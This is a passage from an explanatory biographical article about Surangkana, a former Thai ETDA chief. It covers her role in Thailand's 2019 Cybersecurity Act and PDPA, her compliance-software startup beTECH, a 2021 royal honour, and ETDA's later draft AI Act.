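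### The Cybersecurity Act and the PDPA

The cybersecurity bill moved more slowly. During the Council of State's review, Surangkana told a reporter that the bill should reach the cabinet by the end of the month and that a public hearing would follow (Leesa-Nguansuk, in *Cybersecurity bill to be presented to cabinet this month*).

Not every later draft required the court order she had promised. In the version the government put forward in October 2018, a new cybersecurity agency could seize computers it found "reasonably suspicious" without going to court. According to the Bangkok Post's *The cybersecurity balancing act*, a court would be involved only if the agency kept the equipment for more than 30 days, and there was no appeal. Paiboon, by then a member of an interim national cybersecurity committee, asked how anyone could decide what was reasonably suspicious. Another member, Gen Bunjerd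 Tientongdee, said the bill had "serious flaws". The prime minister, Prayut Chan-o-cha, ordered a review.

Prinya Hom-anek, a member of the NLA committee that examined the bill, said in The Nation's *Rights advocates worry cyber bills a major threat* that the review had changed the rule so that officials would need court approval for every search of a computer or other device, except in critical cases. The revised bill also allowed appeals.

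Suppose officials believe an attacker is using a small Bangkok hosting company's server and want to copy its contents. Section 35, as written in 2015, would have let them obtain the customers' emails and did not mention a judge. The October 2018 draft would have let them seize the server and hold it for a month before a court had any role. Under the 2019 Act, they normally need a judge's approval first.

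However, officials can search, copy or seize first and inform the court afterwards if a committee considers the threat serious enough, according to *Thai lawmakers approve controversial cybersecurity act* (2019). Much therefore depends on who decides that a threat is critical. The prime minister chairs the national committee that sets policy, and the digital minister chairs the one below it. A group of three people can respond to urgent threats immediately, according to slides from the digital ministry, *พระราชบัญญัติการรักษาความมั่นคงปลอดภัยไซเบอร์ พ.ศ. ๒๕๖๒*. Arthit objected that officials could issue orders on suspicion alone, with powers like those of martial law but without its usual limits of time and place.

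The Act's definition of cybersecurity is also wider than the one Surangkana gave in 2015. It covers measures against threats to national, economic and military security and public order, according to Law.asia's *Thailand Cybersecurity Act passed* (2019). The Asia Internet Coalition, which represents large technology companies, complained in *AIC Comment* (2019) of a "loosely-defined national security agenda". In The Nation's *New cyber law will not steal personal data* (2019), the digital ministry replied that the law was meant to protect critical services such as utilities, banking and transport.

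The NLA spent two hours and twenty minutes on the bill on 28 February 2019, and nobody spoke against it, according to Forum-Asia's *Thailand* (2019). The law took effect on 28 May.

The assembly approved the Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) on the same day as the Cybersecurity Act, about two decades after the NECTEC project had begun work on a privacy law. The PDPA resembles the European Union's data protection regulation in some ways. Organisations generally need a person's consent or another legal basis to use that person's data, and people can object to certain later uses. The final draft gave organisations a year to prepare. Critics still objected that six of the eight members of the committee that would enforce it were to come from the government, although the law mostly concerned data about private citizens and companies.

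Profiles call Surangkana instrumental in both Acts. That is well supported for the early drafts, which her agency wrote and she defended in public. By 2019 many other people had reworked the texts. The digital ministry ran the 2018 review, and Saowani Suwancheep chaired the NLA committee and presented the final cybersecurity bill to the assembly (TNA's *Thai Lawmakers Approve Cyber Security Bill*). Paiboon, who had criticised the drafts since 2015, advised that committee. The court-order rule is the part of the final Act closest to what Surangkana had publicly promised, but Sutthichai had also asked for it, and it was restored only because of the 2018 outcry.

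## Leaving government, beTECH and later recognition, from 2019

Surangkana left ETDA at the end of 2019 to start a technology company, although she could have stayed for another two years. Two senior colleagues resigned to join her as co-founders. Soranan Jiwasurat, the deputy executive director, had been at ETDA since it opened, and Jitsai Kengsarikit, an assistant executive director, had joined in 2018. Surangkana had thought of the business in 2018 and told other executives about it, according to *Trio of ETDA executives step down to form startup* (Tortermvasana, 2019).

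She was therefore planning a company during at least part of her last two years in office. In September 2019 she was promoting ETDA's workspace for digital start-ups. Five weeks after the workspace was due to open, the Bangkok Post reported that she would run a firm that advised start-ups and helped them find funding. The 2019 ETDA Act bars candidates for director from holding a stake in a related business, but planning a company does not amount to holding a stake in one, and hers was not due to launch until she had left office. Nobody seems to have objected publicly at the time.

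### The plan for beTECH

The new company, beTECH, was to launch on 8 January 2020. It would start on its own, then grow by forming partnerships and buying promising start-ups. It would also advise young companies, take over some of their management and work with funders to support them. Surangkana wanted about 100 staff, including eight or nine technical support teams, and saw no need for a big building. The goal was to make beTECH Thailand's first unicorn.

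She would not name her partners or say where the money came from. She told Tortermvasana only that the partners included major commercial banks and other financial institutions, well-known universities, "deep tech" firms and producers of digital content. The plan is hard to assess because a "partner" could be a bank that had invested or one that had only agreed to cooperate. The funding mattered because advisory fees alone rarely make a company worth a billion dollars, and buying start-ups takes capital.

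Surangkana also argued that Thai start-ups needed more flexible regulation. She said neighbouring countries nurtured local technology firms and let them expand under looser conditions. She and her co-founders knew the "pain points" of digital businesses in Thailand, including the existing rules.

The newspaper does not name a country or rule that she had in mind, so the comparison is hard to test. A licence requirement for payment companies, for example, raises different issues from a limit on foreign shareholders. Her experience makes the argument somewhat more credible, though she had also been well placed to change such rules herself.

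She saw problems besides regulation, saying that Thai start-ups lacked investors' trust, relied too much on publicity and marketing, and had to expand abroad to become unicorns. A few months earlier, she had similarly said that many of them still failed to meet basic business requirements.

### The turn to compliance software

According to profiles of Surangkana, beTECH opened on 8 January 2020, but they describe a rather different business from the one she had announced. It worked in regulatory technology (software and services that help organisations follow the law) and in technology for government. Later it concentrated on a PDPA compliance platform, which it wanted to offer to businesses across the region.

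The profiles do not name any start-up that beTECH bought or any bank or university that backed it. They give no revenue, client list or staff numbers, so there is no evidence that beTECH reached 100 employees or came close to a billion-dollar valuation.

The change of direction made commercial sense because many small firms that had never employed a privacy lawyer now had a deadline to comply with the PDPA. The act came into effect on 1 June 2022, more than three years after the legislature passed it. PwC's *Personal Data Protection Act BE 2562 (2019)* explains that it covers businesses that handle personal data in Thailand, wherever they are established.

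An undated slide deck titled *Personal Data Protection Act* advertises a product for these firms called be-PDPA. The slides don't mention beTECH or Surangkana, so the evidence for a connection is the product's name and its close match with the profiles' description. The slides date from before June 2022 and include a development timetable from August 2021 to January 2022.

#### How such software works

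Suppose the hotel in Chiang Mai takes bookings through its website. It collects each guest's name, email address and telephone number, and also wants to send former guests special offers.

The hotel first makes an inventory of the personal data it holds. For each item, it records what the data is for and the legal basis for using it. The software turns this into the record of processing that section 39 of the PDPA requires. The later steps do not work well without an inventory, because the hotel cannot protect or delete data it has forgotten about.

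The next step is to obtain consent. The be-PDPA software scans the website for cookies, the small files stored in a visitor's browser, and suggests a category and purpose for each. It can then block cookies until the visitor agrees to them. A separate consent form for the booking service can list several purposes, each linked to the data it needs. A guest can refuse special offers, for instance, and still book a room.

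The software records each choice and gives the guest a downloadable receipt in a format based on a draft international standard. An electronic time stamp makes the record more secure, as it does for an e-Tax invoice. If the guest later complains about unwanted emails, the hotel can check what she agreed to and when. The hotel can also use the software to ask earlier guests for new consent to keep using data it collected before June 2022.

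Suppose she asks for a copy of everything the hotel holds about her. She fills in an online form, and the software logs the request and passes it through a simple workflow. According to the slides, the hotel has 30 days from receipt to respond. Staff use the inventory to find her booking, her consent record and perhaps a note about a food allergy, then send her the answer. A hotel with ten rooms could do this with a spreadsheet and a calendar, but one with thousands of guests could easily lose track of requests that way.

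If someone breaks into the booking system, another part of the product helps staff record what happened and how they responded, with a 72-hour deadline for notification. The record is similar to the tickets ThaiCERT used for cyberattacks, except that the hotel manages the incident itself.

Software of this kind mostly organises evidence. It cannot determine whether the hotel needs a guest's passport number, and it will not find a guest list on a receptionist's laptop unless somebody has connected the laptop or entered the list. Neat records can give a false impression of compliance if the inventory behind them is wrong.

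#### Selling help with the rules

The be-PDPA slides open with "the stakes" and list administrative fines of up to 13 million baht for small and medium-sized firms without proper privacy management. They estimate the market from the number of small and medium-sized firms in commerce and services, but give the same figure for small firms, 139,715, in both sectors. The market is about 177,000 firms if that figure is a shared total, or about 317,000 if each sector has that many small firms.

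One reason the slides give for choosing a product made in Thailand is that it can follow local rules, including an ETDA recommendation on information security for companies that create, transfer and store electronic records. The recommendation's number includes the Thai year 2562 (2019), Surangkana's last year as head of ETDA. If be-PDPA is beTECH's product, her company was using a recommendation from her old agency as a selling point.

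Her wider move from drafting privacy rules to selling help with them raises a similar concern, because officials who expect to work in compliance later may have less reason to keep the rules simple. The move is also awkward given her earlier calls for more flexible regulation, since complicated rules create demand for this kind of software.

The timing does not support a strong accusation, however. Surangkana had the idea for a company in 2018, while the PDPA was still a bill, but the company she described in 2019 was for start-ups. Many others had also shaped the law. Former officials often sell their expertise, and small firms need help with a law like this. There is no known public criticism of her on this point, or reply from her.

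beTECH did not have the market to itself. Stanford CodeX's *PDPA Core*, an entry in a directory of legal technology, describes a Thai competitor that combines advice and training with tools for cookies, consent and data requests. Knowing how officials had written the law may have helped Surangkana win customers, but other companies could read the same Act and build much the same features.

Profiles still list her as chief executive of beTECH, but they cite a company page from June 2021 or earlier, which is weak evidence that she was still running the company in 2026. The profiles list no government post, board seat or advisory role after ETDA, and published accounts of her career include no statement by her on artificial intelligence (AI) or its regulation.

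### The 2021 decoration

Surangkana also received a royal honour, Knight Grand Cordon (Special Class) of the Most Exalted Order of the White Elephant, according to profiles that cite a January 2021 notice in the Royal Gazette, the government's official journal.

King Rama IV founded the order in 1861. It has eight classes, and hers is the highest, one step above the class called "first". Her class ranks eighth in precedence among Thai royal decorations. Many of its holders are generals, senior officials and politicians, including Surayud Chulanont, who countersigned the Computer Crime Act of 2007, and Prayut Chan-o-cha, who was prime minister during her years in the legislature.

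The king grants the order for service to the state or the public. Under a Prime Minister's Office regulation of October 2021, he can do so on his own initiative, and the government screens the people it nominates. Given the regulation's date, different rules probably applied to Surangkana's nomination.

The rank is high, but Thailand gives out many senior decorations. Thairath Online's *Royal Decorations Granted to 20,141 Recipients Including Phumtham, Sabida, and Former Ministers* (2026) reports the total for 2025 across the "sash" classes of two orders, the White Elephant and the Crown of Thailand, so only some of those recipients will have received the Special Class of the White Elephant. Even so, an award like hers need not mark a single outstanding achievement. She most likely received it for her time as an agency head and legislator, since beTECH was only a year old.

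### ETDA after her departure

Chaichana Mitrpant, the senior colleague who had presented ThaiCERT's figures, succeeded her in July 2020, about six months after she left. He was still executive director in June 2026, according to a press release on Thailand4. Under the two-term limit, he would normally have to step down by mid-2028.

Under him, ETDA took on the regulation of AI, which Thailand had begun studying in 2022. According to The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance*, ETDA later held an online hearing on an early draft law and hoped to take it to the cabinet by the end of July 2025.

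A new draft followed a year later. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) dates its release for public hearing to 2 July 2026. Baker McKenzie (2026) gives 9 July, the day the consultation opened according to Digital Policy Alert's *Electronic Transactions Development Agency opened consultation on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). The text was already public by 7 July, when the news service MLex described it, so 9 July may refer to the start of the formal consultation, which ran until 14 August.

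The draft borrows from the European Union's AI Act and sets stricter rules for riskier systems. It would ban some uses, require licences for others and set transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes. Baker McKenzie notes that it would also apply to companies based abroad and impose strict liability, so an injured person would not have to prove fault.

Tun-atiruj (2026) explains in *Thailand draft AI bill blends EU-inspired framework with Thai regulatory approach* that many of the bill's detailed obligations would come later, in royal decrees and guidance from regulators. Ten years earlier, Arthit had objected to a similar feature of the computer crime bill, which Surangkana was then defending. She has no known role in the AI draft.
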